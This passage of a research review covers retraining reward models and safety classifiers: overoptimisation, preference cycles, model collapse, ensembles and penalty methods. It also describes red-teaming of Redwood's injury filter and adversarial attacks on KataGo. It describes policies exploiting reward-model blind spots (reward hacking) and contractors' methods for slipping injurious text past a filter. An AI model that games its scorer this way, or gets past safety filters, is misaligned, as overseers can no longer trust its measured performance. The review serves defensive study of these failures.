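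The scorer's prediction for the final output is almost exactly right, so retraining has not reinforced an error there. The remaining error is in the slope, because the scorer still predicts that quality would rise beyond that output. More labels on the same output can't correct the slope.

Training on a correct label moves the scorer's output for that input towards the truth. All the labels in these experiments are correct by construction, so they can make the scorer worse only on other inputs, by displacing what it had learned about them. Gauthier and colleagues informally describe a scorer that corrects one overrated region after the policy has already moved to another, which fits this account better than the word "reinforces" does.

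A second experiment shows when this happens. Outputs have ten numbers, true quality again has a single peak, and the scorer is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Each of 4,000 rounds adds five new labelled outputs, and the scorer trains on the latest 50, which come from the last ten rounds. The policy at first approaches the peak and then drifts away, while the corrected version reaches it. The researchers then varied the ordinary loop, using five random seeds for each version:

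- With two layers of 256 units, the collapse largely disappeared.
- With the small network and a buffer of 1, 50 or 500 recent outputs, a larger buffer did not reliably help.
- With the small network and all past outputs kept, the policy approached the peak.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that collapse is particularly likely when the scorer lacks the capacity to represent true quality. But the small network succeeded once it had the full history, so it evidently had enough capacity to guide the policy to the peak. With a short buffer, it probably lost what it had learned about regions the policy had left. The larger network may have resisted this better because it could change its predictions in one region with less effect on the others. Even a buffer of 500 covers only the last 100 rounds, so once the policy has spent that long in one area, the scorer trains only on data from that area.

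These results weaken the case that retraining is dangerous in itself. Even without foresight, the ordinary loop worked much better after either of two routine changes. Storing old labels takes little effort compared with collecting them, and DAgger already stored them. However, the results come from a ten-dimensional problem with one smooth peak, and keeping a full history did not help the straight-line model find the best design.

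### The correction in language models

Gauthier and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for 500 rounds, with one prompt per round. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they used ordinary training to make it imitate the highest-scoring one. The judge then compared that response with a reference response, and the scorer trained on the result.

They tested two forms of the correction. One used the judge's true preferences to work out how much the scorer overrated each of the eight responses. The other estimated this from the scorer's last update. If that update lowered a response's score relative to the reference, the scorer had probably been overrating it. In a check on the training data, this estimate had the right sign 93% of the time. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA,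 a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First's win rate, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction without them, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with true preferences, against correction without them | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

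The 63.2% figure overstates what developers could expect from foresight alone, because that version used the judge's assessments of all eight candidates to choose between them, whereas in ordinary training the judge assessed only the response already chosen. The 54.6% figure is fairer, but it falls to 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. Each policy also came from a single training run.

Another difficulty is that the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model and rated each response by the probability that model assigned to its words. A correction based on these ratings favours text that the starting model would write, so it may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty would. The policy trained with this correction also declined to answer some easy questions, including one about vaccines that the ordinary policy answered correctly.

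None of the three comparisons includes the starting model, so they don't show that ordinary retraining made the policy worse. The setup also lacked both of the changes that had prevented collapse in the smaller experiment, because only the scorer's final layer was trained, and only on new comparisons. It is unknown whether the correction would still help a fully trainable scorer trained on all the comparisons, old and new. Experiments that retrain reward models over four rounds give better evidence on the ordinary loop.

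Gauthier and colleagues describe the language-model test as a proof of concept and acknowledge that their derivation requires the scorer's loss to be strongly convex. They checked this condition in the small network at 81 points during training, and it failed at every one. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the simplification, but without strong convexity the full formula may not describe how the scorer would respond.

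### Cycles in the preferences themselves

A loop can cycle even if it has no scorer to exploit. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. It uses known preference probabilities, so its model has no equivalent of a blind spot. Suppose judges prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, as in rock, paper, scissors. This can happen when different qualities decide different comparisons. If the policy mostly gives response 2, the comparisons favour 1. Once it mostly gives 1, they favour 3, and then 2 again.

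Three settings determine whether the policy settles. Let $\lambda$ be the share of compared responses that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely the reference point of the KL penalty follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one that is always the latest policy. As before, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If judges prefer the winner in each pair with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, the policy oscillates whenever

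$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

With 80% preferences and all responses coming from the current policy, training with a fixed reference oscillates when $\beta$ is below about 0.17. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the threshold rises to 0.40. Moving the reference point to the current policy helped in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, but it may therefore make oscillation more likely over many rounds.

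When preferences have a consistent order, the policy may lose variety. Chen and colleagues prove that with $\alpha = 1$ and a sufficiently consistent order, the policy eventually gives the top response every time, even if the second-best is almost as good. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come close to it if the penalty is weak.

To see how often these effects might arise, the researchers built small problems from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. Each problem had four responses, and they compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality. They kept 118 problems with cycles and 4,924 with a strongly consistent order, and ran their equations for 3,000 rounds on each. Stronger updates and a reference closer to the current policy increased both oscillation and loss of variety. Only about 2% of these problems had cycles, and choosing the qualities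 at random probably made cycles more common than they would be under a single standard. The experiment tested the equations on realistic preferences but did not train any language models, so it doesn't show how large the effects are in practice.

### Loops without outside labels

Errors can reinforce themselves when the scorer changes without independent labels. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies a language model that uses the same parameters to answer questions and grade its answers. Training can then raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the grading more generous, and the objective does not favour improving the answers. Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps and ended well below where it started. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that separate policies and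 scorers can also converge on shared shortcuts if they adapt to each other without outside evidence.

Model collapse is a related failure that doesn't require a scorer. It occurs when each in a series of generative models trains on text or images produced by the previous one. According to earlier research summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026), the models first lose rare kinds of output and later produce a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data. Sampling alone can cause the loss of rare outputs. If a model writes a certain kind of sentence once in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model trained on a sample with none may never write one.

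In the retraining loop, by contrast, optimisation makes rare outputs common if the scorer overrates them. The judge's labels also add information from outside the loop, whereas a generator's unfiltered output adds no new information about the original data. A scorer can therefore improve by training on a policy's outputs, even when a generator would get worse by copying them.

Keeping old data helps with model collapse too. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the original data, but not when the output accumulated alongside it. This held for several kinds and sizes of model. Papers disagree about how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the term "model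 collapse", argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent it but has not been shown to be necessary.

Many developers combine the two loops by training a generator only on those of its outputs that a judge or scorer approves. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that the generator still collapses under such filtering, but toward whatever passes the filter, including outputs approved by mistake. People's choices can also act as a filter. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) model a generator whose owner selects outputs for training while its users decide which ones to share and keep. They prove that when these choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, repeated selection cannot preserve variety, give the owner and users equal influence, and make the result independent of the starting model all at once.

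## Experiments on retrained reward models

Researchers have retrained reward models on their optimisers' outputs since 2017. The early experiments compared a reward model that kept receiving new labels with one that didn't, and the one with new labels usually performed better. Two recent studies measured how much overoptimisation remains after retraining and reached different conclusions.

### Early tests of the loop

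When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons collected at the start of training, it captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, for instance, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its volleys repeated the same sequence of moves forever. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games. The agents received up to 6,800 comparisons over the course of training, mostly from a simulated judge with access to the true game score. The researchers then froze the finished reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although a finished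 reward model should make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its game score collapsed.

These reward models had already been retrained throughout one agent's training and had guided that agent successfully. A new agent, however, could behave differently and reach situations that nobody had labelled. Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary exploitation while labels kept arriving. In those three games, retraining therefore stopped the original agent from exploiting the reward model for long, but it didn't make the model safe to reuse with a new agent.

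In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic repeatedly retrained reward models, using human judges and language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring training examples. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the latest policies, added the results to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

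Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One compared only responses from early models. The other took a third of its comparisons from those models, a third from best-of-$n$ sampling and a third from policies trained in the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed dataset, so the benefit came from which responses had been compared, not from extra data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the loop from that of best-of-$n$ sampling, or show that the new reward model was hard to exploit. Crowdworkers' ratings of the loop's policies still did not match the reward models' predictions. The final reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 74% for responses from the early models, 70% for those from best-of-$n$ sampling and 67% for those from the loop. They attribute the decline to better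 responses being harder to tell apart.

The instructions given to judges also affect what retraining can fix. Some earlier policies in the same project recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. To explore bad behaviour thoroughly, the researchers had asked workers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The data therefore contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests, and the reward model learned little except that refusing was better than helping. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this. The researchers partly fixed it by training on more prompts that called for a helpful answer, and proposed asking workers to choose the best response instead.

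Frequent human judgements are too expensive for most research groups. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe for the loop, using a preference model trained on public datasets in place of the human judge. They note that researchers widely report that the loop works much better than training on a fixed dataset. But a better policy doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model has fewer blind spots.

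### Four rounds with a gold scorer

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimisation over four rounds, the first of ordinary training and the other three of retraining. They extended Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold scorer with 7 billion parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a policy with 410 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold scorer picked the better one. They trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They graded the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions and repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

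In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances if each policy restarted from the original model. The gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score shrank from round to round. The gains were small after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained in the fourth in every setup the researchers tried.

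They compared training a new reward model on the latest comparisons alone, on a sample of the same size from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Training on everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from all rounds did slightly better than using only the latest data, and ensuring that the sample included every instruction exactly once made little difference.

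By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons and the other two had 1,000 each, so its advantage may come from having more data. The two smaller datasets are better evidence for retraining itself, because they were no larger than the first round's dataset, yet reward models trained on them avoided the first round's collapse. Labels on optimised outputs were therefore more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's outputs, as in Bai and colleagues' controlled experiment.

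A control run with 4,000 labels on the starting model's outputs would show how much of the pooled dataset's success depended on the loop. The first reward model had only 1,000 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 to do much better than chance. The threshold may be different here, but some of the improvement over the rounds could come simply from having more data.

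Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the two sets of scores, after rescaling both to the same average and variance. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The discrepancy eventually rose in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round. But it doesn't depend on which response received which score, so two scorers could rank the responses in opposite orders and still have a discrepancy of zero. In the last round, training on only the latest comparisons kept the discrepancy consistently low, even though pooling the data produced better policies.

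### Restarting the policy

Restarting each policy from the original model was the safest choice. When the researchers continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same data sampling method, policies restarted from the original model improved every round.

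The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged training. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses a policy produces, so a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time has few alternatives to learn from. Its outputs also make uninformative pairs for the judge. An accurate new reward model may therefore be unable to repair a policy that was damaged by training on an earlier one.

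One compromise started each round from a weighted average of the previous policy's parameters before and after training. Performance improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but this method could not fix the most badly overoptimised runs. Restarting also has a drawback: it discards everything the policy has learned, so only the reward model and its data carry progress forward.

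Each restart also repeats Ibarz and colleagues' test, in which a fresh policy trains against a frozen reward model. The fourth-round reward models did much better than the first-round ones but did not pass completely. More rounds might not be enough for them to pass completely. Wolf and colleagues note that the convergence theorem for repeated retraining generally doesn't apply here, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy.

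### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three combinations in a single round of training:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{cautious}} = R_{\text{mean}} - c\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i).$$

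Suppose that five reward models give one response scores of 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all give another response a score of 2. Averaging favours the first response, whose mean is 2.6, because of one model's high score. The first response's worst score is 1, and its variance is 10.2, so its cautious score with $c = 0.5$ is $2.6 - 0.5 \times 10.2 = -2.5$. The second response scores 2 on both measures, so using either the worst score or the cautious score would select it.

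Coste and colleagues used the same gold scorer as Wolf and colleagues, and tested ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In their main best-of-$n$ tests, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels. The worst-case and cautious methods showed no overoptimisation up to $n = 12{,}500$, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the policy considerably worse.

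Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. Their ensembles also beat single reward models, particularly when each member was pretrained separately, but policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the researchers trained for factual consistency and too long when they trained for general quality, while chat assistants overused formulaic layouts. Coste and colleagues' reward models all came from the same pretrained model, which makes shared errors more likely.

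The models in an ensemble also need a common zero point, which training on comparisons doesn't provide because it only determines the differences between scores. Each model can therefore add a different constant to all its scores, and the lowest score in the ensemble might come from the model with the lowest constant rather than the one that scores the response lowest relative to other responses. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which keeps every model's scores centred near zero.

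An ensemble needs more computing resources as models are added, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single model with three output layers needed fewer resources and achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Researchers have also used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which outputs to label. This was crucial to reducing the number of comparisons Asghari and colleagues needed. In the Atari experiments, however, it made some of Christiano and colleagues' results worse, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random.

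The reward models from successive rounds of retraining can be used as an ensemble. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and merging the models into one by averaging their parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters did about as well as using only the latest reward model, and neither matched pooling the data. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.

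The early members probably make such an ensemble less accurate, since they never trained on later outputs. If the first reward model overrates a region by 10 points and the other three score it correctly, the average is still 2.5 points too high. Taking the lowest score would remove this error, but a good response would then get a low score if even one outdated reward model underrated it. A single reward model trained on the pooled data learns from every correction, and running it during policy training takes less compute than running four.

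### Retraining on known exploits

Baldo and colleagues, mostly at the health company Sword Health, worked with human preferences rather than a gold scorer that was right by definition, as Wolf and colleagues' was. Their reward model for clinical counselling was trained on about 30,000 examples based on psychologists' annotations. They used it to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy for 200 steps, with 512 responses per step. They estimated true quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

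Training on the reward model alone raised the MindEval score to 3.69, but the score then fell to 3.37 while the reward kept rising. By then, about 60% of the policy's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

In a separate run, a language model had compiled a list of 20 undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to favour, such as asking several questions at once. Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 new training pairs, which they added to the original 30,000. The preferred response in each new pair showed none of the patterns and had an original reward score above the 75th percentile. The rejected response answered the same prompt and showed at least one pattern.

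The retrained reward model scored 78.61% on held-out comparisons, almost the same as the original's 78.48%. Test accuracy is a poor measure of blind spots, so the more important test was to train a policy against the new reward model. The policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing.

The researchers also searched for exploits of the new reward model and found 15, which they describe as mostly different from the first 20, but at least six look very similar to earlier ones. For example, both lists include asking several questions at once, under the same name, and repeating the patient's words before asking a question, with slightly different wording. The lists don't show how common each pattern was, so retraining may have made the old ones rarer without eliminating them.

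Many of the original 20 exploits involved padding, but one of the new ones was to give very short replies, such as "Night." Retraining may have overcorrected by teaching the reward model that shorter is better, since the rejected replies in the training pairs were often padded.

The failure may also stem from how the researchers chose the preferred responses. The responses only had to avoid the listed patterns and score well under the old reward model, and nobody judged whether they were good. They could easily have contained exploits missing from the list.

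Suppose one response in five contains an unlisted trick, which is unrelated to the listed patterns and lifts every response containing it into the top quarter of scores. The trick would then appear in 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In 64% of pairs, only the preferred response would contain it, and in 4%, only the rejected response would. Training on these pairs would strengthen the reward model's preference for the trick, much as retraining did when Hahm and colleagues built a bias into the policy.

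### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' alternative, called Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score:

$$R_t(x) = R(x) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of active penalties that } x \text{ triggers}).$$

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for faults in the high-scoring ones and can add one penalty to the list if the fault appears in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model checks every new response against the list. A penalty stays active until the sampled responses no longer trigger it. This process produced the list of 20 patterns.

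The researchers also tested the method on creative writing, using a public reward model trained on people's preferences between stories. Here they measured quality with EQ-Bench, which is scored from 0 to 100.

| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, with penalties | Writing, reward model only | Writing, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
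| Benchmark score at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward-model score late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The penalties helped more than early stopping could have. Even at step 200, both penalised policies scored higher than the best checkpoint from ordinary training. Their scores still fell from their peaks, but by less than half as much as in ordinary training.

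About half of the late improvement in counselling came from one of MindEval's five categories, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated or formulaic phrasing. Most of the penalties target such habits, so a large gain there is unsurprising. The other four categories improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The language model that wrote the penalties also rated the conversations, but ratings of the same conversations by two other language models showed gains at least as large.

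The method can only respond to a fault after it has begun to spread. Responses opening with "Okay" became more common at the same rate as in ordinary training until a penalty specifically targeted them. A fixed penalty of half a point may be too small if a pattern earns more than that from the reward model. In counselling, several of the most common patterns persisted at low rates until the end.

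The penalties also depend on a language model's standard for good counselling. One of them covers phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which some counsellors might consider good practice. Checking every response adds computation to training, although Baldo and colleagues point out that the method avoids retraining the reward model and starting the policy again. The penalties also improved results when combined with the retrained reward model.

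### Why the results differ

In both studies, policies could still overoptimise against a retrained reward model. Retraining greatly reduced the damage in one study, but the same rise and decline returned in the other.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Baldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of retrainings | Three | One |
| New training pairs | 1,000 per round | About 15,000 |
| Source of the new labels | Gold scorer | Old reward model and a list of faults |
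| Size of the policy | 410 million parameters | 35 billion parameters |
| Measure of true quality | The same gold scorer | A separate benchmark |

Neither study tested which of these differences matters, so any explanation is an inference. The source of the labels is probably the most important difference. The gold scorer could correct any error in the optimiser's outputs, including ones nobody had noticed, whereas the pairs in the counselling experiment could correct only the listed faults and may have reinforced others.

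More rounds alone would not explain the difference, because Wolf and colleagues saw an improvement after even one retraining when they restarted the policy each time. Still, a second round aimed at the 15 newly discovered exploits might have helped in the counselling experiment. The amount of existing data may also have contributed. Wolf and colleagues' pooled dataset doubled in the second round and had quadrupled by the fourth, whereas the counselling dataset started much larger and grew by half.

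Simulated preferences also make the task easier. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, quality is judged one response at a time, and the same fixed function provides both the labels and the final grades. In the counselling experiment, psychologists' preferences shaped the reward model, but a language model graded whole conversations against different criteria, so even a perfect model of the psychologists' preferences might not produce the best MindEval score.

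Some faults may exist only across many replies. Opening a reply with "Okay" is a fault only because most of the replies do it, so a judge comparing two replies has little reason to object. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot fully represent this fault, however many correct labels it receives. Baldo and colleagues let the reward model see up to four of the policy's own replies in a conversation, but the MindEval score still rose and then fell.

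A larger policy may find more kinds of exploits, although in Gao and colleagues' experiments, policy size barely affected the KL divergence at which overoptimisation set in. The reward model's capacity could matter more, since a larger network helped a lot in Gauthier and colleagues' simulations.

### A decisive comparison

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could start with one policy and one reward model and retrain the reward model in several ways. Each version would have the same capacity, the same number of rounds and the same number of old and new pairs. Only the new pairs would differ:

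| New responses from | Labels from |
|---|---|
| The starting policy | Independent experts |
| The optimised policy | Independent experts |
| The optimised policy | The old reward model and a list of faults |

Comparing the first two versions would show how much it helps to judge the optimiser's outputs, and comparing the last two would show how much fresh judgement helps. The experiment should also include a control model retrained on the original data with a new random seed, since a new reward model may make different errors even without new data.

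The researchers should then train new policies against each frozen reward model, with several seeds and up to the same KL divergence. This step is necessary because, in the Atari results, a reward model that worked well inside its own training loop could still fail when used to train a new agent. Experts who supplied none of the labels should grade whole conversations as well as single replies. The researchers should also count how often each old exploit appears, to distinguish a repair that failed from one that worked but led the policy to new exploits.

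Running the same design with a small and a large policy would show whether policy size matters. Repeating it with a gold scorer instead of the experts would show how much simulated preferences overstate the benefit of the retraining loop. A large developer could afford the human labelling. Bai and colleagues' controlled experiment used about 15,000 human comparisons from each of its three sources, and Baldo and colleagues' retraining used as many comparisons without any new human judgements.

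## Retraining against an attacker who keeps searching

A developer who trains a policy against a reward model decides when the search stops, but someone trying to get a harmful text past a safety filter can search for as long as they like and may need only one success. Retraining can therefore aim to make a scorer reliable until the developer stops searching, or to make it withstand an attacker who keeps going. The second goal is harder, and a scorer can meet the first while falling far short of it.

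Let $F$ be the set of inputs that a scorer accepts although their true quality is unacceptable, and let $q$ be the distribution of outputs from a particular optimiser after a particular amount of search. The two goals are

$$\text{bounded robustness: } \Pr_{x\sim q}(x\in F)\le\delta, \qquad \text{worst-case robustness: } F=\varnothing,$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate that the developer can tolerate. Suppose that a scorer has 1,000 unrelated blind spots and that a planned training run would lead the policy into three of them. Correct labels in those three achieve bounded robustness but leave 997 for an attacker. A KL penalty also helps only with bounded robustness, because an attacker has no reason to stay near the starting model.

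Nobody can prove that $F$ is empty for a large neural network doing a realistic task, so researchers measure how much effort it takes to find an element of $F$.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to get close to worst-case robustness on a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier rejected any continuation that seemed to describe a character being injured, and the language model tried again until one passed.

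The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier considered safe. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce many more. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. People labelled all the new passages, and the team retrained the classifier on them, removing one ordinary passage for each new one to keep the total constant.

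| | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious passages missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary test data | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated share of filtered continuations with an injury | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| How often raters preferred filtered to unfiltered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

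Without a filter, about 2.4% of continuations contained an injury. The first classifier achieved most of the reduction before any adversarial training, because the team set it to reject anything with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. At that strict threshold, it also rejected a quarter of the harmless passages. The difference between 0.003% and 0.002% is well within the margin of error. By a rough calculation, telling those two rates apart would take about three million labelled passages for each classifier.

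The team estimated that finding a failure in the first classifier by labelling random passages would cost about $10,000, whereas a contractor attacking it with the tool could find one for about $8. Retraining doubled the time a contractor needed, but that was still less than half an hour, even though the filter failed only a few times in 100,000 on ordinary text. If the search resembles random draws, the time it takes is inversely proportional to the number of failures left to find, so the doubling means that retraining removed about half of the failures this attack could reach.

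The experiment also gives some evidence that retraining removes errors rather than replacing them with new ones. Ziegler and colleagues found that the final classifier caught most of the passages written to fool earlier versions, while passages written to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The remaining failures had therefore mostly been there from the start, and the attackers turned to them once easier ones were gone. These later failures also seemed milder. The worst of ten sampled from attacks on the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the final one only implied that someone's father had died.

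The researchers later wrote that their original announcement had been too positive, and that they had fallen well short of their aim of a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. After publication, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

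They also found that the classifier had not properly learned its new examples. At the ordinary 50% threshold, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted passages as safe, although most of them described injuries. It may have had too few parameters (304 million) or too little data to learn what the passages had in common. The team suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from recognising features specific to the contractors' writing.

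The researchers thought a better-run project might do better. Most of the contractors' passages were borderline cases, so the training data contained few blatant injuries like the exploding eyes. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted passages, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. More frequent updates would have forced them to find new ones. The researchers therefore did not conclude from the project that adversarial training cannot work. Nate Thomas, a co-author, later said that a sentiment classifier from Meta had seemed substantially less robust than theirs.

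### Beating superhuman Go programs

Adversarial training has a better chance of working in the board game Go, because the rules determine who won and so every label is correct. KataGo, a freely available Go program, has a neural network as its scorer, which estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. KataGo also searches ahead before each move, and it plays better when the search has more steps, called visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

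In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could ask KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not see its parameters. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early, and won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

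Repeating the attack on the protected version produced a completely different strategy. The new attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, although its training had used only about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Human amateurs could beat the attacker easily. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

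KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a retrained network using only 32 visits. But after further training against the retrained networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

### Three defences against new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of KataGo that had been trained for longer on ring positions. They also ran a retraining loop for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. Their third defence was a Go program that used a vision transformer, in case KataGo's usual type of neural network was causing the problem.

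They then trained new attackers against the finished defenders. The 27% figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's account of the work.

| Defender | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
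| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker from the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and the newer ring attack to its training in February 2024. The May version still lost most of its games to an attacker that used a larger ring.

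Within the nine-round loop, retraining worked well against attackers that had stopped learning. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on, given enough search. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from every previous round. The loop therefore did not cycle as some of the simpler examples did, but the next attacker could usually find another way to win.

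The new attacks were often slight variations on old ones, with rings that differed in size, location and the shape of the attacker's stones inside them. A person who has learned to handle one version can handle the others about as easily, but the defenders' corrections did not carry over in this way. The attack games used in training may have been too similar to one another. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, which limited the number of different attacks the defender could learn from. Incorrect labels cannot explain the failure, and neither can a shortage of attack games, which made up nearly a fifth of the defender's practice in the nine-round loop.

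*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo may have one or two faults that more adversarial training could fix, or so many that a new attacker can always find another. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and nine rounds are too few to rule this out.

Retraining made some attacks harder. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much, whereas the original attack had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo at high levels of search. But the last attacker trained in the loop won 42% of games at an even higher level of search. Testing only against the separately trained attacker would have made the defender look much safer than it was.

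### Language models trained against an attacker

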